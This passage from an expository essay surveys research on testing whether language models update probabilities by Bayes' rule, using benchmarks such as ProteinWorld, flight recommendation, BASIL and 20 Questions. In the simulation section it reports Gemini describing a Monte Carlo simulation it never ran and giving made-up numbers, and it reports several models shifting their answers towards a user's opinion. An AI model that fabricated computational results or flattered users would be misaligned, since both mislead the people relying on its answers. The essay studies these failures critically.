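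GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar named the company, and much less coherent when they added a news headline or told it to start from the frequencies of past returns. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase its incoherence tenfold. This matters for a test of updating because evidence usually comes with other details, and a model whose credences are coherent on a bare question may become incoherent when the evaluator adds context.

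Li and colleagues used 160 texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. When they asked about each label separately, Jev's three credences added up to 1.14 on average, rather than 1. Judged by its token probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Newer or larger models may do better on the simplest check, which is whether credences in an event and its negation add up to 1. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's did so almost perfectly.

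A system can be well calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match how often events happen, and still be incoherent. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods for improving calibration did not reduce how often this happened.

### Coherent credences that ignore the evidence

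A system's beliefs can be coherent even if they are unreasonable or ignore the evidence. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Li and colleagues describe a system that assigns probability 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negated label, which passes all their checks without using the texts.

A system can satisfy the law of total probability and still ignore evidence. Suppose it gives an email a 5% chance of being phishing before the filter runs, 5% if the filter flags it and 5% if the filter doesn't. These probabilities satisfy the law whatever chance the system gives to a flag, because any average of 5% and 5% is 5%. The system treats the flag as irrelevant, much as Carnap's equal weighting of state descriptions treats past observations as irrelevant to the next one.

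The axioms also don't restrict how credences change from one moment to the next. The imaginary model that raised its probability of cancer from 0.6% to 87% after an abnormal mammogram could have given "no cancer" 99.4% before the result and 13% after it, so its credences would have added up to 1 both times. The evaluator needs the likelihoods to see that the model moved too far.

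## Tests in which the evaluator supplies the prior and the likelihoods

The easiest way for an evaluator to know the likelihoods is to choose them herself. She can tell a system that 5% of a company's email is phishing, that the company's filter flags 60% of phishing emails and 6% of harmless ones, and that it has just flagged an email. The prior odds are 1 to 19 and the likelihood ratio is 10, so the only correct posterior, apart from rounding, is 34%. When she had only the company's records, she had to accept any posterior from 4.8% to 51%.

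The evaluator writes a program that picks a hypothesis at random according to the prior, then generates evidence according to that hypothesis's likelihoods. The prompt gives the system the same prior and likelihoods and tells it to take them as true, so it can't justify a small update by doubting the figures. The system sees the evidence and gives a probability for every hypothesis, and a second program calculates the exact posterior from the same inputs. Because the first program can produce new numbers and invented names each time, the system can't have seen the questions in training.

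### Measuring the distance from the exact posterior

With two hypotheses, the evaluator can compare shifts in log odds. With more than two, she needs a single number for how far the system's probabilities are from the correct ones. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. If p stands for the reference posterior's probabilities and q for the system's, then

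KL(p ‖ q) = the sum, over all hypotheses, of p × ln(p / q)

Suppose the reference posterior for three hypotheses is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the system answers (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The three terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence are 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.176, 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277, and 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069. They add up to 0.17 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A value of 0.17 means that the reference posterior gives the true hypothesis about 1.19 times the probability that the system gives it, on a geometric average weighted by the reference posterior.

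Swapping p and q changes the result, here to 0.12, and in other cases the difference is far larger. If the system answers (0.8, 0.2, 0), it has ruled out a hypothesis that should have a probability of 10%, and KL(p ‖ q) is infinite, while the reverse divergence is only 0.11. If the evidence has instead ruled out the third hypothesis, so that the correct answer is (0.8, 0.2, 0), but the system answers (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), then KL(p ‖ q) is 0.11 and the reverse is infinite.

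Filbry and colleagues use the forward divergence, KL(p ‖ q), because they think discarding a plausible hypothesis does more harm in science than being slow to drop an implausible one. Their concern is justified under Bayes' rule, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

To avoid infinite scores, they raise every probability below one in a million to that value. The system that answered (0.8, 0.2, 0) then scores about 1.06. With a floor of one in a billion it would score 1.75, so an average over many questions can depend heavily on a few zeros and on the floor chosen. An evaluator should report both the average and how often the system gave zero probability to a hypothesis that was still possible.

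### ProteinWorld

Filbry and colleagues built a test called ProteinWorld, in which a system has to work out which class a protein belongs to. A language model invents names for the classes, their attributes and the experiments that measure them, and a program fills in random probability distributions. Each world has eight classes, eight attributes and six experiments. The system receives the prior and all the distributions. In each of six rounds, it chooses an experiment, sees the result and states its probabilities for the eight classes. Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds and made each class the true one once in each world, which gives 40 runs.

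A system can do badly here because it misreads the results or because it picks uninformative experiments. Filbry and colleagues therefore made two comparisons. To assess updating alone, they applied Bayes' rule to the results the system actually saw and measured the KL divergence of the system's beliefs from that posterior. They also compared the system with a Bayesian program that chooses its own experiments, which shows how much both kinds of error hurt the system's performance overall.

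For example, in a smaller world with four classes, an experiment finds that a protein's "helix-torsion index" is −1.47. The index has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43 in the class Xylocorein, and a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81 in Nebulase. Under a normal distribution, the likelihood of the reading is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and practically zero for the other two classes. The likelihood for Xylocorein is about 29 times that for Nebulase, so with equal priors their posterior probabilities should be 96.7% and 3.3%.

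Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, gave Xylocorein 64.3% and Nebulase 35.7% when it had to answer immediately. Xylocorein was the more probable class, so the model would have passed a test that scored only the top class. But its odds were 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1, and the KL divergence was 0.32. In reasoning mode, where the model writes out its working before answering, it gave exactly the right figures.

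The full experiment followed the same pattern. Filbry and colleagues tested five models without reasoning, and none updated accurately. The stronger ones often identified the right class but gave it the wrong probability, and the weaker ones did no better than guessing. By the last experiment, all five gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the Bayesian program did. Three of the models also have a reasoning mode. When it was on, their divergence stayed close to zero however many results they had to combine, and Gemma 4 31B gave the true class as much probability as the Bayesian program did. The remaining errors were arithmetic slips or answers cut short when the model reached its length limit. The models also rechecked correct answers at great length, which would take a lot of computation in a system that updates thousands of times.

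### Invented simulations

In the harder version of ProteinWorld, some attributes depend on others in complicated ways and the experiments give noisy readings, so no formula yields the likelihoods. The standard remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a likelihood by generating a large number of random cases and averaging over them. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on this version with reasoning alone and with the ability to run code. They also looked closely at its answers to one small example with four classes:

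| Class | Reference posterior | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 37.2% | 10.2% | 54.6% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 26.6% | 84.7% | 0% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 21.4% | 0.8% | 45.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 14.8% | 4.3% | 0% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini recognised that it couldn't solve the problem by formula and correctly chose Monte Carlo simulation. It couldn't run a simulation, but it described one anyway and reported made-up results, which gave Somatoplexin 85% instead of the correct 26%. (Google releases only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so this account rests on the summary.) Gemma 4 31B recognised that it couldn't run code and tried to approximate the answer by hand instead.

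When instructed not to simulate, Gemini often reasoned as though every protein in a class had the average value of an attribute. It therefore assigned zero probability to two classes whose correct probabilities total 42%. With probabilities floored at one in a million, its KL divergence is 4.9, compared with 1.07 for the invented simulation, and nearly all of the difference comes from those two zeros.

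With access to code, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each class, and its divergence from the reference posterior fell to about 0.001. The reference posterior also comes from a simulation, so part of this gap may be sampling error in the reference. Across all runs, access to code brought the divergence close to zero and brought success in identifying the protein to the same level as the Bayesian program's.

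An evaluator who read only Gemini's explanation might have been impressed, because the method was right and the numbers looked plausible. Even when the reasoning is sound, the evaluator needs to check the numbers against the exact posterior. She also has to decide whether the system may run code during the test. If it won't be able to run code for its users, a good score with code is weak evidence of how good their answers will be.

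### Coin flips

Biased coins provide a simpler task with an exact answer. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), cited by Filbry and colleagues, tested language models on sequences of flips from biased coins. The word "enough" in the title matters when we interpret such a result.

Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 flips. A reasoner with Carnap's λ = 2 should give the next flip a 66.7% chance of heads, and one with λ = 10 should give it 60%. A system that ignores its prior and repeats the observed frequency will answer 70%. With 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the three answers are 69.96%, 69.8% and 70%. A system that only copies frequencies is then almost impossible to tell from a Bayesian with either prior, so short sequences are a better test of whether a system combines the evidence with the prior it was given.

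### Training a model on a Bayesian's answers

If a model updates badly, its developers can try to train it to do better. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a model recommends flights. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes the task and examines the trained models' internal workings.

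In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which flight the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and always prefers the flight with the highest weighted total. A choice therefore has a likelihood of 1 under any set of weights that gives the chosen flight the highest total, and 0 under any other. A Bayesian program can track the probability of every set of weights and recommend the flight with the highest expected total.

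Qiu and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma 2 9B. One learned from the flights that the Bayesian program recommended, including its mistakes, and the other learned from the flights the user preferred. On new examples, the first copy agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%. The untrained model's rate was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

A model learns less from correct answers than from a program's guesses, probably because after one or two rounds nobody could work out from the evidence which flight the user will prefer. The correct answer then contains information that the model cannot infer, whereas the program's recommendation always follows from what the model has seen.

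Many different beliefs lead to the same recommendation, so we can't tell much about the size of a model's updates from its agreement on the best flight. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained probes to read each model's beliefs about the user's weights. After four rounds, the beliefs decoded from the first copy had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the Bayesian program's, compared with 0.40 for the second copy.

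They also tested whether the models used these beliefs. They averaged a model's internal activity over 500 examples in which the user had, say, a strong preference for low prices, and blended this average into its activity in other conversations. The model's recommendation should then change if the new belief would change the program's, and otherwise stay the same. The first copy behaved this way 77% of the time, with the two kinds of case weighted equally. The second did so 52% of the time, close to chance. Changing the activity at a single token and layer had no effect, which suggests that the model doesn't store the belief in one place. They therefore made the change across 33 tokens and eight layers.

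Tsvilodub and colleagues also put the decoded beliefs into the Bayesian program's formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the program from 84% to 86% for the first copy and from 69% to 78% for the second. The first copy was therefore already choosing about as well as its beliefs allowed, so most of its remaining error lay in the beliefs. The second copy had worse beliefs and made poorer use of them. This conclusion depends on how well the probes read the beliefs, and the probes were trained on the Bayesian program's beliefs, not on an independent record of the models' beliefs. The experiment with altered activity makes the conclusion more credible for the first copy, but all of this evidence comes from a single task.

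### Finding which part of the update went wrong

Most evaluators can't look inside the system, and the KL divergence doesn't explain an error. Suppose the prior is 50% and the correct posterior is 75%. A system that answers 60% and one that answers 87% both have a divergence of 0.05, though one moved too little and the other too far. Answers that scatter randomly around the right one also have a positive average divergence, because the divergence is never negative.

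A method that economists take from David Grether's work of 1980 separates two common kinds of error. The evaluator asks many questions with different priors and likelihood ratios, and then fits the equation

posterior log odds = b × prior log odds + a × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule requires a and b both to be 1. If b is below 1, the system gives the prior too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. If a is below 1, it gives the evidence too little weight.

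With a prior of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 9, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the right answer is 50%. Each error moves the answer in a different direction:

| Weight on the evidence (a) | Weight on the prior (b) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the last row, the system makes both errors and still gets the right answer because the errors cancel out. One question is never enough to identify a system's errors. The hypothetical model that went from 0.6% to 87% after an abnormal mammogram might have had a = 1 and b = 0.03, meaning it gave almost no weight to how rare cancer is. But a = 3.4 and b = 1 would give the same answer.

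The evaluator can separate the two weights by including some special cases. When the prior is 50%, the prior log odds are zero, so only a, the weight on the evidence, affects the answer. When the evidence is equally likely under both hypotheses, the log likelihood ratio is zero, so only b, the weight on the prior, affects it. A system with b = 0.5 would then move from a prior of 10% to 25%, even though the evidence is irrelevant. In the other questions, strong evidence shouldn't always go with high priors, or the regression can't separate their effects.

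She should also add a constant to the equation, because some systems lean towards an answer whatever the evidence. The small models that Guo and colleagues tested leaned towards whatever option a hint named. They responded only weakly to the hint's declared accuracy, which implies that *a* is about 0.25 for one model and 0.07 for the other. Without a constant, the regression would attribute part of that lean to one of the two weights.

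Answers of exactly 0% or 100% are a problem because their log odds are infinite. If the evaluator leaves them out, an over-reacting system will look more moderate than it is. If she replaces them with 1% and 99%, a and b will depend partly on that choice. She can make such answers rarer by asking less extreme questions, and can report separately how often they still occur.

### Weak and strong evidence

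A single value of a describes a system well only if the system over-reacts or under-reacts equally to all evidence, which people don't. Most laboratory studies have found that people change their beliefs too little, but Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that those studies seldom used weak evidence.

Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people a single card from one of two decks in each of twelve rounds, and asked them to estimate the chance that it came from each deck. The green deck had more spades and the purple deck had more diamonds, or the other way round. A computer picked between the decks with equal probability, so the prior was always 50% and base-rate neglect couldn't affect the answers. Changing the mix of suits produced sixteen strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios from about 1.02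 to 20.

Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. On average, people treated evidence with a log likelihood ratio of S as if its log likelihood ratio were about 0.88 × S^0.76. This curve implies the following answers:

| Likelihood ratio | Correct posterior | Posterior implied by the curve | Weight on the evidence (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.25 |
| 1.22 | 55.0% | 56.4% | 1.29 |
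| 2.7 | 73.1% | 70.7% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 95.3% | 88.4% | 0.68 |

People switch from over-reacting to under-reacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, where the correct posterior is 64%. If an evaluator ran one regression on answers that followed this curve at all sixteen strengths, she would estimate a to be about 0.74. Because strong evidence has the most influence on the fit, she would conclude that people under-react and miss their over-reaction to weak evidence. She can avoid this by estimating a separate value of a for each strength, as Augenblick and colleagues do in a second experiment.

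That experiment had another 500 participants and used priors of 1/4 and 1/3 as well as 1/2. The pattern was the same, and people gave the prior 98% of its proper weight on average. In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning before and after events such as a successful shot. They over-reacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and under-reacted to baskets in the fourth. The correct answers for basketball came from an outside statistical estimate, so they are less certain than those for the cards.

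Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people usually know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shift their estimate of its strength towards an intermediate value. The effect was stronger in people whose answers were more erratic and in those who did worse on a short test of reflective thinking. Both findings fit this explanation, though other theories could also predict them.

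Language models may not share this pattern, and a model that calculates the answer in reasoning mode does not need a rough estimate. But the low values of a for the small models in the hint experiment suggest a similar insensitivity. An evaluator testing for over-reaction to weak evidence will usually need token probabilities, because stated numbers are too coarse to separate 50.5% from 51.1%.

### A credence that fell from 0.96 to 0.51

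*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) contains an apparent case of extreme base-rate neglect. The paper describes a system that looks for surprising scientific findings by measuring how much experimental results change a language model's beliefs. In an addition from February 2026, the researchers tested whether a model can combine its prior with new evidence unaided. GPT-4o initially gave the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a credence of 0.96. After they showed it 25 statements that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it, its credence dropped to 0.51.

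Agarwal and colleagues intended the 50 statements to be perfectly balanced. If they were, the likelihood ratio was 1 and the credence should have stayed at 0.96. Its drop to 0.51 gives a b of about 0.01 in Grether's equation, as if the prior had almost no effect. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the drop this way, and suspect it comes from training to follow instructions, which may teach models to rely on whatever is in the prompt.

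But equal numbers of statements for and against don't guarantee a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose each statement would support the hypothesis with probability 0.7 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. Then 25 statements on each side cancel out. Now suppose the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, because contrary evidence should be rare if a claim this strong is true. Then 25 contradictions are far more than we would expect if the hypothesis were true, and the credence should fall almost to zero. On that assumption, the model moved too little. Agarwal and colleagues didn't specify how the statements arose, so we can't tell from this example whether GPT-4o neglected its prior. An evaluator could find out by stating the two probabilities in the prompt.

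Agarwal and colleagues' own remedy is to ask the model for a true-or-false verdict many times before it sees the evidence and as many times afterwards, then add the two sets of votes together. If all 30 votes were "true" before and 15 of 30 were "true" afterwards, the combined credence would be about 0.74. This stops the prior from disappearing, but it is not quite Bayes' rule applied to the evidence either, because the prior and the later answers always count equally, however strong the evidence is.

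### Inference in a model that someone else chose

A perfect score on these tests shows that a system can calculate a posterior from a probability model it is given. Filbry and colleagues think that language models with suitable tools could already handle complex belief updates in scientific discovery. Their results support this for the calculation, but the ProteinWorld prompt lists every class that exists, the distribution of every attribute and the behaviour of every instrument. Scientists rarely have such a list, and much of their work is deciding what should be on it.

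An evaluator can bring the test closer to real work by withholding some of this information. She might replace the filter's false alarm rate with the results of a trial on 200 harmless emails, or leave out how the evidence came to be in the prompt. The system then has to supply part of the probability model. But removing information makes more than one answer reasonable, so she again has to mark against a range.

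The exact posterior can also be a poor guide when the model supplied is wrong. In the small ProteinWorld example, suppose the helix-torsion index had been 12 instead of −1.47. That is more than twelve standard deviations above the average for Nebulase, but the reading is even less likely for the other three classes, so Bayes' rule makes Nebulase practically certain. A careful scientist would suspect a faulty instrument or a fifth class of protein. A system that allowed for this by giving Nebulase only 50% would have a KL divergence of 0.69, while a system that answered 100% would get the best possible score, zero.

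## Tests against the system's own prior and likelihoods

An evaluator can check a system's posterior against the system's own prior and likelihoods when there are no agreed ones to put in the prompt, such as when the question is whether a war will start next year. The same check works for moral judgments and anything else the system will assign probabilities to.

### Four questions and a calculation

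Suppose the hypothesis is that a country will invade its neighbour next year, and the evidence is that it has called up its reservists. The evaluator asks for four numbers:

1. How probable is an invasion, before any news of a call-up? The system answers 0.3.
2. If the country is going to invade, how probable is the call-up? It answers 0.8.
3. If the country is not going to invade, how probable is the call-up? It answers 0.2.
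4. Given the call-up, how probable is an invasion? It answers 0.80.

Multiplying the system's prior by its likelihoods gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for an invasion and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for no invasion, so by Bayes' rule the probability of an invasion should be 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The system reported a higher probability, 0.80. Moving the odds from 3:7 to 4:1 requires a likelihood ratio of about 9.3, but the system's own likelihoods have a ratio of 4.

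The four answers are inconsistent, but any of them could be at fault, so the calculation doesn't prove that the system over-reacted. A posterior of 0.80 would be correct if the prior were 0.5, or if the probability of a call-up without an invasion were 0.086 instead of 0.2. The evaluator needs other evidence to find out which answer to distrust.

She should ask each question in a new conversation, so that the system can't fit its likelihoods to a posterior it has already given. Each question also has to include the same background, because the likelihood of a call-up depends on what else has happened at the border.

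The test combines four noisy answers, so a single trial is weak evidence. If each answer varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, and the errors are independent, the discrepancy between the reported and the implied shift has a standard deviation of 0.6. The discrepancy here is 0.85, which could be due to chance. Averaging ten repeats of each question reduces that standard deviation to about 0.19.

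Rounding distorts likelihood ratios more when the evidence is specific. For example, a call-up of exactly 40,000 reservists on a Tuesday is improbable whether or not an invasion is coming. If the system's likelihoods are 2% and 0.5% but it rounds to whole percentages, it will answer 2% and either 1% or 0%, and the ratio becomes 2 or infinity instead of 4. To avoid this, the evaluator can describe the evidence more broadly or ask directly how many times more probable it is under one hypothesis than the other.

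### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, ran this kind of test on thousands of cases without asking the models anything, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to pieces of text. In one example, the text begins "My favourite author is", and the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as continuations give the prior odds between the two. Inserting "I prefer reading social observers" before that sentence gives the posterior odds. For the likelihoods, they put each author's name first and measured the probability that the model then assigns to "social observers". Using odds avoids having to list every author a person might name, because the odds between two authors don't depend on the others.

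Each case yields an expected shift, which is the logarithm of the model's own likelihood ratio, and an observed shift, which is the change in its log odds. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two shifts across all cases. It is 1 if the cases fall exactly on a rising line when one shift is plotted against the other, and 0 if the shifts have no linear relation.

Imran and colleagues had GPT-4o write the texts, in ten categories such as novelists and schools of philosophy. Combining pairs of answers, pieces of evidence and opening remarks gave 6,460 cases per model. Their table covers ten models from five families, six of which appear here:

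| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope of observed on expected shifts | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2, large | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3, small | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3, large | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, small | 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5, large | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

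Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a network learns in training). Imran and colleagues conclude that larger models update more consistently with Bayes' rule. But about a quarter of the best model's shifts went in the opposite direction from what its own likelihoods required.

All of these models were only pre-trained to continue text, with no further training to follow instructions or to reason before answering. The largest had about 14 billion parameters. The trend may not hold for the much larger models that people now use, or for models that have been further trained as assistants.

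### What the correlation leaves out

A perfect updater would have a slope of 1, but the slopes in Imran and colleagues' table range from 0.30 to 0.48. Suppose the model's own likelihoods imply a shift of 2.0 in log odds, which should raise a credence from 50% to 88%. With a slope of 0.45, the shift is 0.9 and the credence reaches only 71%. If the model shrinks every shift by the same factor, or adds the same amount to every shift, the points still lie on a straight line and the coefficient is still 1.

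The coefficient also depends on how varied the evidence is. Suppose a model has a slope of 0.45 and its shifts also vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.9. Its coefficient is 0.71 if the expected shifts have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.89 if they have a standard deviation of 4. An evaluator therefore can't compare coefficients from two sets of questions unless the evidence is similarly varied in both. Larger models could also have higher coefficients because they give more extreme likelihoods, if they do, so part of the improvement with size might not be better updating.

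Imran and colleagues tried a direct measure of error, the average squared difference between the observed and expected shifts, and found a different problem. It can give a better score to a model that learned nothing than to one that learned something. A model that gives every word the same probability has expected and observed shifts of zero, so its error is zero. In a less extreme case, a model that should move by 0.4 and ignores the evidence has a squared error of 0.16, while one that should move by 4 and moves by 2 has a squared error of 4.

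The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Another abstract of the same paper by Imran and colleagues, on a co-author's website, reports results for the error measure and concludes that larger and more capable models are *less* coherent with Bayes' theorem. An evaluator should report the coefficient, the slope, the size of the error and how far the evidence should have moved the system.

The low slopes don't prove that the models under-reacted, either. The probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and "social observers" may follow one author's name more naturally than another's for reasons unrelated to their readers' tastes. Suppose such wording effects account for half of the variance in the measured log likelihood ratios, and a model updates perfectly on the other half. Its slope would be 0.5 and its coefficient 0.71, close to the largest Qwen model's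 0.48 and 0.74. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes where the evidence text was less probable, which fits this explanation, though they don't commit to a cause. They also acknowledge that the probability of a text may be a poor measure of the credence a model would act on.

### Sycophancy as a departure from Bayes' rule

Language models often shift towards whatever opinion a user expresses, a tendency known as sycophancy. It is hard to distinguish from reasonable updating, because someone's belief in a claim can be evidence that the claim is true. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by asking each model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, then asking for the posterior again with an opinion added to the question.

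The questions covered three subjects: how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a custom was acceptable in a given country. The baseline prompt contained the evidence and nobody's opinion. A second version added that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would occur, and a third said instead that the user believed it. If the user's opinion changes the model's answer more than the named person's does, the extra change is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

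The effect is clear in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. On average, a stranger's opinion moved its log odds 0.08 away from that opinion, while the user's moved them 0.55 towards it. Starting from 50%, the model would move to 48% after the stranger's opinion and 63% after the user's. GPT-4o mini moved 0.32 towards a stranger's opinion and 0.40 towards the user's, or from 50% to 58% and 60%, so most of its movement would have happened whoever held the opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards the user's opinion, by 0.15.

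A second measure is consistency. Atwell and colleagues calculate the posterior that follows from the model's own prior and likelihoods, then take the root mean square difference between it and the posterior the model reports. Even without any opinion in the prompt, this error was large, from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. The error also depended on how they asked for probabilities. GPT-4o mini's error rose to 0.42 when they asked how many times out of ten it would answer yes, instead of asking for a percentage.

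The user's opinion did not always increase the error. GPT-4o mini's average error fell slightly, from 0.197 to 0.184, but this average combines two opposite effects. The opinion pushed answers upward, which raised the error by 0.097 where the baseline answer was already above the model's own Bayesian posterior and reduced it by 0.104 where the baseline was below. For example, if a model's own figures imply 63% but it reports 50%, a user's enthusiasm might lift the answer to 58%. The answer would then be more accurate for a reason unrelated to the evidence. An evaluator who looks only at average error could wrongly conclude that deferring to the user is harmless.

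The Bayesian posterior used in the consistency measure leaves out the user's opinion, which can itself be evidence. Suppose a model expects people to hold the right opinion 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%. An opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should move the log odds by 0.41, almost exactly as far as GPT-4o mini moved for its users. The measure would count that movement as a departure from Bayes' rule. The comparison with a stranger solves this problem only if the user is no better informed than the stranger. A more complete test would ask the model how likely this user would be to hold the opinion if it were true and if it were false, and include both probabilities in the calculation.

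Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on the 600 questions where its posteriors were closest to the Bayesian ones implied by its own prior and likelihoods. The difference between the effects of the user's opinion and a stranger's dropped from 1.16 in log odds to 0.12, mainly because the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

### Twenty questions

Small inconsistencies can build up over several pieces of evidence. Filbry and colleagues tested this with the game of 20 Questions, as a companion to ProteinWorld, in which they supplied the likelihoods themselves. The model tries to identify an animal by asking up to twenty yes/no questions, and the test used forty different animals as answers, one per game.

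Filbry and colleagues took the likelihoods from the model, because nobody has a table of how probable "yes" is for every animal and every question. After each answer, the model rated how well each animal on its current list fitted all the answers so far. A program started with equal probabilities for all the animals on the list and multiplied each one by the model's own probability of each answer for that animal. If the model were consistent, its overall ratings would match the program's result. The model dropped animals from the list and added new ones during the game, which Filbry and colleagues accept as a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating.

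Without written reasoning, all five models drifted far from the posteriors implied by their own priors and likelihoods after a few questions. They also ended up giving the right animal a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that chose its own questions did, and the weaker models almost never found the animal. The three models that could reason before answering were much more consistent when they did so, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

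Multiplying likelihoods like this assumes that, for a given animal, the answers are independent of each other. This assumption is usually harmless, but it fails when a question is ambiguous. For a hippopotamus, a model might give a 50% chance of a "yes" to each of "Does it live in water?" and "Is it aquatic?", because the answers depend on how the person answering classifies hippos. The program would put the chance of two yeses at 25%. But someone who says yes to the first question will almost certainly say yes to the second, so the right figure is close to 50%, and a model that took this into account would appear inconsistent. The error could be much larger with evidence such as two newspaper reports based on one source. The evaluator can avoid this error by asking for the likelihood of the second piece of evidence given both the hypothesis and the first piece.

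### Consistency over many rounds

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tracked the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient through games in which a model must infer something hidden about another player. In the simplest, the model repeatedly plays a two-action game against an opponent of one of two types, each of which chooses its actions with fixed probabilities. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%, the model should double its odds on the first type each time it sees A. The other two games were a form of poker, where the opponent's card is hidden, and The Chameleon, where players try to identify the one who doesn't know a secret word.

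Sobotka and colleagues obtained beliefs in two ways, by asking the model and by training probes on its internal activity. In the early rounds, updates in the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than updates in the stated ones. Both became less consistent as play continued. The coefficient for internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game, and by the third turn in the other two games. In Llama 3.1 70B, the reported slope for internal beliefs in the repeated game began near 1 and later fell below it, so these beliefs first moved about as far as Bayes' rule requires and then too little.

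An evaluator who tested only two rounds could give Llama 3.1 70B a good mark for an ability that fades over a long negotiation. One possible cause is that the model's internal record of the game is uneven. In round 15, probes recovered the opponent's first and latest actions most easily and those from the middle rounds least easily.

Some of the decline may also come from the measurement. As evidence accumulates, credences approach 0 or 1, and in log odds a move from 95% to 98% is as large as one from 50% to 72%. A probe that can't distinguish 95% from 98% will make the system seem to update too little in later rounds even if it doesn't. The evaluator could check by comparing early and late rounds in which the credence is near 50%.

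### Consistent nonsense

Suppose a system thinks that a company's filter flags 6% of phishing emails and 60% of harmless ones, when the filter actually flags phishing emails more often than harmless ones. If the system lowers its credence that a flagged email is phishing from 5% to 0.5%, it gets a perfect score on this test because the update follows from its own prior and likelihoods. A system that treats all evidence as irrelevant would also get a perfect score.

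Defenders can reply that the test is meant to check only whether a system combines its prior and likelihoods correctly. Knowing how often filters flag harmless emails is a different ability from combining that knowledge with a prior, and a developer who wants to improve a system needs to know which ability is weak. Logicians similarly call an argument valid even when its premises are false. I think this reply works as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence that the posterior is reasonable.

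The mathematics behind one such test has the same limit. In 1988 Arnold Zellner treated updating as a process that turns input information (the prior and the likelihoods) into output information (the posterior and the overall probability of the evidence). As *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) sets out, he compared the two with this quantity:

the average, weighted by the reported posterior, of ln [reported posterior × P(E) / (prior × likelihood)]

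In the invasion example, the two terms are 0.8 × ln(0.304/0.24) = 0.189 and 0.2 × ln(0.076/0.14) = −0.122, which sum to 0.067. This sum is the KL divergence between the reported posterior and the one Bayes' rule gives, with the reported posterior as the first argument. It is zero only if the two posteriors are the same. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) stresses that it measures agreement with the prior and likelihood, not closeness to the truth.

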